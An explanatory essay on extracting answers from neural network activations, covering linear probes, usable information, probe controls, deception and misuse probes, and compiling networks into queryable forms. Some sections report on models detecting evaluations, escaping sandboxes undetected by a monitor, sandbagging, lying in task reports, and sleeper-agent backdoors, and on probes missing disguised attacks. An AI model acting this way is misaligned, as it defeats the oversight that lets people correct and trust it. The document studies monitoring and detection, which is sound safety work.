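# Making learned representations answer human questions

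## What it means for a representation to answer a question

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the network does well at some task. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Good prediction depends on much that people would also like to know, such as which of two claims in a text is true. A trained network encodes some of this information in lists of numbers that people cannot understand by looking at them. For about ten years, researchers have tried to get answers to human questions from these lists, at first with small statistical classifiers and recently with language models that take the numbers as input and reply in sentences.

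### Networks, layers and activations

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. An activation is the list a layer produces for a given input at a given position in the text. An activation with d numbers is a vector h, a point in d-dimensional space. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its result to a running total, so an activation from the middle of the network includes the results of all the layers before it. A representation is the way the network encodes information about its inputs in these activations.

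OthelloGPT, a small transformer from *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022), is a convenient case because people can check everything about it. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip each other's discs by enclosing them. The network has 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its training data were lists of randomly chosen legal moves, and its only task was to name a legal next move. It never received the rules or any sign that a board exists.

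The training score here depends only on the moves the network names. If an internal arrangement leads to legal moves, training keeps it, even if a person would struggle to find the state of one square among the 512 numbers. Similarly, a language model's score depends only on the tokens it predicts. Getting better at the task does not necessarily help either. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review of work that compares representations in people and machines, lists training tasks and goals among the things that shape a representation, and cites evidence that better image recognisers often match human judgments of similarity less well. It also cites a set of tests in which most vision models matched people poorly, but a learned linear transformation (a fixed re-weighting and mixing of the numbers) could narrow the gap, because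 much of what people care about was already in the activations in an inconvenient form.

### The problem

Suppose a clinic keeps its appointments in a diary, ordered by date. A clerk can see at a glance who came on 3 March, but needs an afternoon to find out how often Mrs Okafor came last year, although the diary contains every one of her visits. If the clerk spends an afternoon copying the entries onto cards filed by surname, all later questions of that sort become quick to answer, even though the cards contain only facts that were already in the diary.

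A reader, in what follows, is any procedure that takes an activation and returns an answer to a query, and a conversion is a map t from the original representation to one from which a simpler reader can answer. The problem then has the following parts. There is an input x with its activation h(x), a set Q of queries, and a class R of readers that are cheap enough to use, for instance all those that take a weighted sum of the numbers and compare it with a threshold. The task is to find a t such that for every query in Q, with y(x) as its correct answer, some reader r in R satisfies

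average over inputs x of loss( r(t(h(x))), y(x) ) ≤ ε

where the loss measures how wrong an answer is and ε is the error that the person asking will tolerate. If t leaves the activation as it is and R holds only linear readers, this reduces to the definition of a "linearly represented" feature that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose.

The effort that goes into t also has to count, because an unlimited t could work out every answer itself and write it in the first slot, which would make the statement empty. A conversion is worth the effort when many queries or many inputs share it, as with the card file. It also matters whether anyone knows Q in advance. Cards filed by surname don't help someone who asks which ailments were common in winter, and some methods for converting representations are intended to serve questions that nobody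 has asked yet.

### Present, cheap to read, used

When researchers report that a model "represents" something, they may mean that the information is present in the activations, that a simple probe can extract it, or that the model uses it. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The standard measure of presence is mutual information. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a philosopher's account of when an internal state counts as a representation, defines it as I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise at learning X and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. No conversion that works from h alone can raise this quantity, so it limits what any such conversion can recover, but the limit is often too high to be useful. For example, the list of moves in an Othello game fully determines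 the position, so an activation from which the moves can be recovered contains the whole board in this sense, whether or not the network has computed anything about the board. A conversion can, however, raise usable information, which is what a reader with limited resources can learn from a representation.

OthelloGPT shows how much the two can differ. Li and colleagues fitted readers to classify each square as black, white or empty. Readers with one non-linear step did well and linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network but asked instead whether each square held a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), one belonging to the opponent ("yours"), or no disc.

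| Reader and question | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| No activation, always guess the likeliest state | 61.8% |
| Linear, black / white / empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black / white / empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 99.6% |

The gap arises because a disc's colour is the product of two quantities. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m × s, and no weighted sum of m and s equals their product or even has the same sign in all four cases. A linear reader that can find m therefore fails on colour. Flipping the sign of m on white's turns fixes this, but without that step, someone using a linear reader to look for black and white discs would conclude that the network had mostly lost track of the board. The network represents discs as the player's own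 or the opponent's because of its task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on this distinction.

Neither accuracy figure shows that the network uses any of this information. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature when it carries information about the feature and also plays a causal part in behaviour that concerns it. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink that was available at the printing works but does not represent it, because nobody uses that information to find their way. Testing for a causal part requires changing the activations and seeing what the model does. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations for a square that held an opponent's disc, then compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over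 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. The network therefore relies on the board information, though perhaps not on that alone, because late in a game it often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full position becomes readable.

How much of this a person needs depends on their purpose. An accurate reader that takes little compute is enough for someone who only wants to know the position, but not for someone who wants to know why the network moved as it did.

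### Concepts as directions

The "mine" and "yours" result is part of a larger body of evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. On this view, each concept has a vector w. The weighted sum w·h gives the degree to which the concept applies to the input, and adding a multiple of w to the activation h makes the model behave as if the concept applied more. The idea goes back to word vectors, where researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If the hypothesis held for every concept, linear readers would be enough, which would remove much of the conversion problem, though one would still have to find the directions.

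Researchers disagree about the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features as directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical work as overwhelmingly in favour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version, that all features are directions, "almost certainly false" for language models of the usual design, but grants that many features are close enough to directions for linear methods to be useful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ over when two representations count as the same. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the favourable evidence comes from particular features in particular models. Lee and colleagues observe that the weak version, that some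 features are directions, is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. That seems right, and it means that successfully answering one question from a representation is weak evidence that the next can be answered too.

Their survey reports that in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map takes the activation for a country to the one for its capital, but that no such map was found for companies and their chief executives. The difference between the two kinds of relation is how often the pairs occur together in the training text. Earlier work had found that models learn both relations well, so a model may answer a question correctly when asked directly even though a linear reader of its activations fails.

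The best-known counterexample to the idea that each concept has one direction is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that models arrange the seven days in a circle and use the circle when they add days. It also reported that the circle respects continuous time, with the hours of the day falling between one day and the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes the claim about continuous time. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing an activation along the circle left the model's predicted hour almost unchanged. The days behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring. A single direction still can't capture them, since no one vector added to a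 day will always yield the day after. But a linear reader can still answer "is it Tuesday?", because a straight line can separate any one of seven well-spaced points on a circle from the other six.

### What makes an answer correct

The statement of the problem took the correct answer y(x) for granted. Where that answer comes from depends on what the query is about.

People can answer a question about the input, such as whether a square is black or a text mentions a date, by looking at the input. Questions about the world are harder. Suppose a network predicts what a security camera will show, and someone asks whether a thief has tampered with the camera. The footage may look the same either way, so a person who labels examples by watching it will label some of them wrongly. The network's activation holds at best the network's own estimate of the answer, so even a method that reads that estimate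 perfectly will give a wrong answer when the estimate is wrong.

Sometimes one wants the model's estimate, even if it is wrong. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines models' tendency to classify an argument as valid because its conclusion sounds plausible. To find the direction for "valid", the study averages the activations for arguments the model classified as valid and subtracts the average for those it classified as invalid, whether or not the model was right. Because the study is about the model's internal "beliefs", using true labels would have meant counting an accurate reading of a mistaken belief as an error. However, labels taken from a model's output cannot expose a belief that the output contradicts, which is the case an overseer most needs to catch.

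Questions about future behaviour have no ground truth when they are asked. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes auditing models for concerning behaviours before deployment among the tasks of oversight. An auditor can stage the situation in question and watch what the model does, but the model may detect the staging. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of later AISI tests.

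### Why written reasoning is no longer enough

Until recently there was a cheaper way to learn what a language model was computing. Models worked through hard problems in writing, in a text known as the chain of thought, and a person or another model could read it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, finds that several of the properties on which such monitoring depends are weakening, and the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are doing so "faster than we anticipated". Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. By 凤凰网's account, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models that AISI had tested before,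 the limit was about 6 minutes. (Both figures are estimates of difficulty.)

In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did and nobody intended this. Ordinary progress may be the cause. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) find that a base model that predicts text better also reasons better without writing anything down. They also find that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. They expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

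Watching what models do is at best a partial substitute for reading their reasoning. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, but when it did try in the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts got out without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Written reasoning is also still useful, since models told to leave something out of it struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. But when a model solves a problem without writing, there is no text to inspect, and its intermediate steps exist only in the activations. Pachocki and colleagues mention both activations and actions as places where monitors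 could look.

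## Reading answers with small probes, and measuring how readable they are

The easiest way to look for an answer in activations is to fit a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and learns from labelled examples while the network stays fixed. Researchers first used probes mostly to find out what language models encode about grammar, and Google now uses them to catch misuse of its Gemini models. People have argued for years about what a good probe score means.

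### Fitting a linear probe

Chemistry offers an example in which the labels are beyond dispute. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, took networks that had learned to predict an energy property of molecules from their atoms and bonds. They wanted to know whether the activations also showed which chemical groups a molecule contained, such as a ketone or an aromatic ring. They ran a set of molecules through each network and saved the activation h that a chosen layer produced for each one. A chemistry program then labelled every molecule 1 if it contained the group and 0 if it didn't. They split the labelled activations into a training set and a test set, and used the training set to fit a weight vector w and an offset b. A linear probe of this kind gives the probability of "yes" as

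p(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and fitting it means adjusting w and b until the average of −log p(correct label) is as low as possible. Finally, they scored the probe on the test molecules, which had played no part in the fitting.

A probe's score needs a baseline. For aromatic rings, a probe on a network called GCN reached an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.993, but a probe on the raw description of the molecule already reached 0.972. For ketones, a probe on the raw description reached 0.811, and probes on the best networks reached 0.999. A probe on a network called GIN reached only 0.738, so GIN's processing had made ketones harder to read than they were in the raw description. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that untrained networks with random weights encoded as much about some properties as trained ones did.

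A language model produces an activation for every token, so a probe for text also needs a rule for combining tokens. The simplest rule is to average w·h over the whole text. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model has computed the activations anyway.

### Why mutual information is the wrong measure

Mutual information seems the natural way to express how much an activation reveals about an answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this view and followed it to an awkward conclusion. Suppose that a language model f gives every sentence S its own activations. This is a mild assumption, since two different sentences would hardly ever produce exactly the same long list of real numbers. Then f has an inverse, and because processing can never add mutual information, for any answer T

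I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S).

The two ends are equal, so the middle term equals them too, and the activations hold exactly as much information about T as the sentence did. Training doesn't change this. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that a code giving each sentence its own whole number would preserve just as much.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, by this measure, looking for syntax in activations is "nonsensical", and that anyone who still wants an estimate should use the strongest probe available. But their own experiments showed that the measure was incomplete. They estimated how much more information about parts of speech there is in the representations of BERT, an early transformer language model, than in simple word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. The estimate was higher for BERT in only five of the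 eleven languages tested. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because a probe trained on a limited number of examples falls short of the ideal one. They ended by urging researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. It starts from a set V of permitted readers, for instance all linear probes. Each reader f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. It can also guess with no input, written ∅. Then

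H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

H_V(Y|∅) = the same, for readers that receive no input

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The last line is the usable information, also called V-information, which measures how many bits looking at X removes from the best permitted reader's surprise. It can't be negative, because V must include readers that ignore their input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Fitting a probe and measuring its average −log₂ p on test data gives an estimate of H_V(Y|X), and Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of such sample-based estimates. For simple families of readers, the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labeled examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

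A small example shows how computation can create usable information. Let a and b be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the answer be their product ab. The permitted readers are logistic probes like the one above. With no input, a reader does best by giving both answers probability ½, so H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit.

Now the reader has both a and b. It computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c, and its loss is log₂(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is s if the answer is +1 and −s if it is −1. There are four equally likely cases.

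| a | b | ab | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −w₁ − w₂ + c |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −w₁ + w₂ − c |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | w₁ − w₂ − c |

Whatever the weights, the four margins add up to zero. The loss is a convex function of m (its graph curves upwards), so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. Seeing a and b therefore doesn't lower the reader's loss, and the usable information is 0 bits, even though a and b together determine the answer and their mutual information with it is 1 bit.

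Suppose a conversion adds ab as a third number. A reader that puts weight k on it and ignores the rest has margin k in all four cases. Its loss is about 0.45 bits when k = 1 and 0.01 bits when k = 5, so the usable information approaches 1 bit as k grows. One multiplication makes the answer readable without increasing the mutual information. Each disc colour in OthelloGPT was likewise the product of "mine or yours" and whose turn it was.

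The multiplication is trivial for someone who knows what to multiply. Most of the difficulty of conversion is in finding the right computation among the many possible ones. Someone who doesn't know it could give the probe every product of two numbers in the activation, but OthelloGPT's activations have 512 numbers, which makes 131,328 products. There are more than 22 million products of three numbers, and a probe on all of them would need a vast set of labels.

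### Information that no feasible conversion exposes

Sometimes nobody can find the computation at all. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Anyone with the public key can turn plain text into encrypted text, and a computer with no limits could reverse the process, so both versions have the same mutual information with, say, the topic of the message. Let t be decryption and V a set of ordinary language-processing programs. Then

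I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

The conversion t exists, and someone with the private key can compute it easily, but no known method can compute it in a practical time without the key.

So no method can be guaranteed to make everything in an activation readable. If a model reads a page of encrypted text and its activations preserve the characters, they also contain the message in Shannon's sense, but any method that revealed the message would have to break the cipher. This limit matters less for facts the model acts on. Its later layers must respond to those facts, so a computation no bigger than the model can detect them. That isn't guaranteed for facts that are only implied by what the model has stored.

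### When the probe does the work itself

Usable information depends on V, and a larger V allows stronger probes. Given a lossless encoding and enough labels, a strong probe can learn nearly any task, so its success may reflect the probe more than the network. The same problem affects the maps that researchers fit before they intervene on a model's activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had from its activation in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe could succeed because the activation encodes grammar, or because the activation only identifies the word and the probe has memorised from its training examples which words are usually nouns. To measure how well a probe can memorise, they built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays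 the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the extra capacity added only 0.1 points on the real tags but 21.6 on the random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score on random tags to 80.6% and barely affected the score on real ones, whereas dropout, the usual precaution against overfitting, did not reliably help. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second on the real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, the gap between real and random scores (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt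 and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead came from words being easier to identify there.

Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between a probe that reads grammar and a probe that learns it a "false dichotomy", because they argue that the two are the same thing. They also object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. Other evidence suggests that this method leaves less of the work to the probe than classifiers do. Yet it scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, so selectivity would have ranked it last. A score on random labels is therefore not necessarily due to the probe alone.

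Someone who only needs to know which words are nouns can accept a probe that mostly works out the answer itself instead of reading it from the representation, provided that it stays accurate on new text. But a claim about what the network encodes needs a control for the shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, fits probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

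### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. In its setup, Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are predictable from the activations, a probe can compress the message, but Bob needs the same probe, and sending it to him also takes bits.

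In their "online" scheme, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob each fit the same probe to these labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block, which takes them to 0.2%. They refit the probe, go on to 0.4%, and continue in this way to the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its activations, probe fitted so far)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K the number of possible labels. A probe that learns from few examples predicts the early blocks well and so makes L short.

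On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, a gap of less than 6 points, but the description length was 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for random ones. At the input layer, accuracy was lower on real tags (93.7%) than on random ones (96.3%), but the description length was still shorter for real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. A second scheme, in which Alice sends the probe's weights directly, gave similar results. Voita and Titov conclude that needing few examples and needing only a small probe are both signs of strong regularity in the activations.

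The number of labels matters in safety work, where confirmed examples of deception are scarce. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines a version of usable information that depends on how many labelled examples the probe has seen. It starts at zero and converges on I_V as examples accumulate, but it can be negative in between. Because BERT activations have so many dimensions, a probe trained on very few labels overfit and did worse than one that ignored the activations. A representation that looks highly readable with a million labels may therefore be useless with fifty.

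Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues propose, deals with a different problem. Often a simpler source B, such as the identity of the word, already answers most cases, and one wants to know what the activation h adds. The obvious approach is to subtract the score of a probe on B from the score of a probe on h. But if h encodes only the hard cases that B leaves open, it will score worse than B and look worthless. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give B to both probes and compute

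score of a probe on (B, h) − score of a probe on (B, 0)

where the zeros fill the place of the missing activation. With log loss, this estimates the usable information in h about the answer beyond what B supplies. For coarse parts of speech in ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second, but conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word itself could have provided.

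Probes for deception also need this kind of check. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested whether probes on text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The probes had learned to tell which model wrote a text, so they caught 89% of cases when the test data mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

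### Probes for deception and misuse

Early results on deception were encouraging. Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. It built the probes from generic pairs of exchanges in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes predicted the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, without any information about the trigger. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested more varied scenarios, including role-play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across its test sets. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat raised a false alarm, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this performance "insufficient as a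 robust defence against deception".

Later work supports their caution. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best probe reached only 0.722 on two new datasets pooled together. In one of the new datasets, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical word for word and only the system prompt differed. Most of the probes scored above 0.95 there, which they could do by detecting the instruction to lie. In the other, a role-play dataset where the deception was in the answer itself, the best probe scored 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had scored 0.964 on that dataset with Llama-3.3-70B, plausibly because that model is larger.

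Such a drop might mean that the new activations lack the information, or that the probe learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026) separate these possibilities in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while a probe trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869 using 100 directions taken from the role-play activations. The information was present and linearly readable, but the probe trained on role-play labels had missed it. Restricting that probe to about 14 well-chosen directions, with its weights still fitted on role-play alone, raised its sandbagging score to 0.832. But choosing those directions required labelled sandbagging examples, and an overseer facing a new kind of deception doesn't have such examples. When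 a language model chose directions without these labels, using descriptions of what the directions seemed to encode, the score was 0.662.

The labels are another weak point, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie for such experiments don't meet this condition, which makes earlier results, good and bad, hard to interpret. They trained 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the model had learned to lie in training. This is a serious problem for probes because overseers worry more about lies learned in training than about lies told on request.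 Further training of a model can also make its probe less accurate.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a monitor on live traffic has to use a strict one. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations in testing, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, this probe would raise about 23 false alarms for every high-stakes conversation it caught.

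Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a sharper contrast in AI agents that carry out everyday tasks with email, shopping and payment apps. They checked each agent's report to the user against the record of what it had done, then replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted probes to that model's activations. For outright false claims by Gemini agents, the AUROC was 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, the probe caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs, and at 5% it caught all of them. But runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length, and 5% would flag more than half. Because the activations came from a model reading the transcripts, the result shows that lies can be detected from the transcripts but gives little evidence about what the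 lying agent represented.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of probes in use. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mainly on short prompts and tested on harder material, including attacks inserted into very long code and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts.

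| Reader | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
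| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 500 tokens contributes less than a thousandth of the average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it had learned this on short prompts. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution but can cause false alarms, since a very long harmless prompt offers many chances for some token to score high by accident. Averaging within a sliding window of ten tokens and taking the highest average was a workable compromise. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

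These changes did not solve the problem of deliberately disguised attacks. The windowed probe still missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, twice as many as the prompted model. However, Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, with fairly similar overall error. They recommend using both, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower measured error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

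## Compiling a network into a form with guaranteed fast answers

A probe's accuracy is an average over test examples, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a new input. Some small networks can be converted into a form from which a simple algorithm can answer queries quickly and without error, which means setting ε to 0 in the earlier statement of the problem. If a network's inputs and output are all 0 or 1, it computes a Boolean function that accepts or rejects each possible input. A person may want to know how many inputs it accepts, or which parts of an input were enough to determine the decision. These queries are about the behaviour of the whole network, whereas a probe's query is about what one activation contains.

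### Paying once

Knowledge compilation is the branch of AI that studies conversions of this kind. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) describes a slow offline step that translates a logical formula into a target language. Chosen queries then take polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the compiled form's size. The paper compares more than a dozen target languages by how compact they are and by which queries and transformations they make fast. Transformations include fixing the value of a variable and joining two compiled forms with "and".

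All of these languages are circuits of AND and OR gates whose inputs are variables or negated variables. Without further restrictions, it is hard even to check whether a circuit accepts any input. The two main restrictions together make it easy to count the inputs a circuit accepts. A circuit is decomposable if the parts that feed an AND gate never share a variable, and deterministic if no two parts that feed an OR gate can be true at once. The fraction of inputs that an AND gate accepts is then the product of the fractions for its parts, and the fraction for an OR gate is the sum. Each further restriction makes more queries fast but can make the compiled form larger.

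| Target language, most compact first | Is any input accepted? | How many are accepted? | Do two forms always agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AND/OR circuit | hard | hard | hard |
| Decomposable circuit | fast | hard | hard |
| Decomposable and deterministic circuit | fast | fast | unknown |
| Ordered decision diagram | fast | fast | fast |
| List of all accepted inputs | fast | fast | fast |

"Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Darwiche and Marquis advise listing the operations needed and choosing the most compact language that makes all of them fast. They also note that people don't need to be able to read the target language, since only algorithms have to work with it.

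### A worked example

Take a single unit with three inputs that outputs 1 when 2a + b + c ≥ 2. An ordered decision diagram for it has three nodes, each of which tests one variable:

- Node A tests a. If a = 1, accept; otherwise go to node B.
- Node B tests b. If b = 0, reject; otherwise go to node C.
- Node C tests c. If c = 1, accept; otherwise reject.

We can count the accepted inputs from the bottom up. Node C accepts half of the inputs that could reach it. Node B rejects when b = 0 and passes the rest to C, so it accepts ½ × ½ = ¼. Node A accepts everything with a = 1 and a quarter of the rest, which makes ½ + ½ × ¼ = 5/8, or 5 of the 8 possible inputs. The diagram also shows that a = 1 alone suffices for acceptance, because that branch leads straight to "accept".

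Listing all eight inputs would be just as easy with three variables, but 256 variables have about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. The same calculation still visits each node of the diagram only once.

A short calculation gives the number of queries that justifies a conversion. Let F be the cost of the conversion, c the cost of a query before it and r the cost after it. Then q queries cost F + rq instead of cq, so the conversion pays for itself after

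q = F / (c − r)

queries. With F = 1,000,000, c = 100 and r = 1, that is about 10,100 queries. Making the compiled queries entirely free would lower the figure only to 10,000, so once r is small, further gains have to come from a cheaper conversion. If the original query is hopelessly slow, as counting over 10⁷⁷ inputs would be, a single query can justify the cost. But any change to the network's weights means paying F again.

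### Which questions are hard to ask of a network

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer several questions about the decisions of three kinds of model: decision diagrams that test each variable at most once on any path (which include decision trees), single linear units, and neural networks with several layers.

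| Query about one decision | Decision diagram | Linear unit | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k input values reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular input values guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k input values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest does the model accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

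Every entry other than "polynomial" marks a problem for which nobody expects a fast general algorithm. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P is the counting version of NP. The entries describe the worst case, so a problem may be easier for a particular network. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

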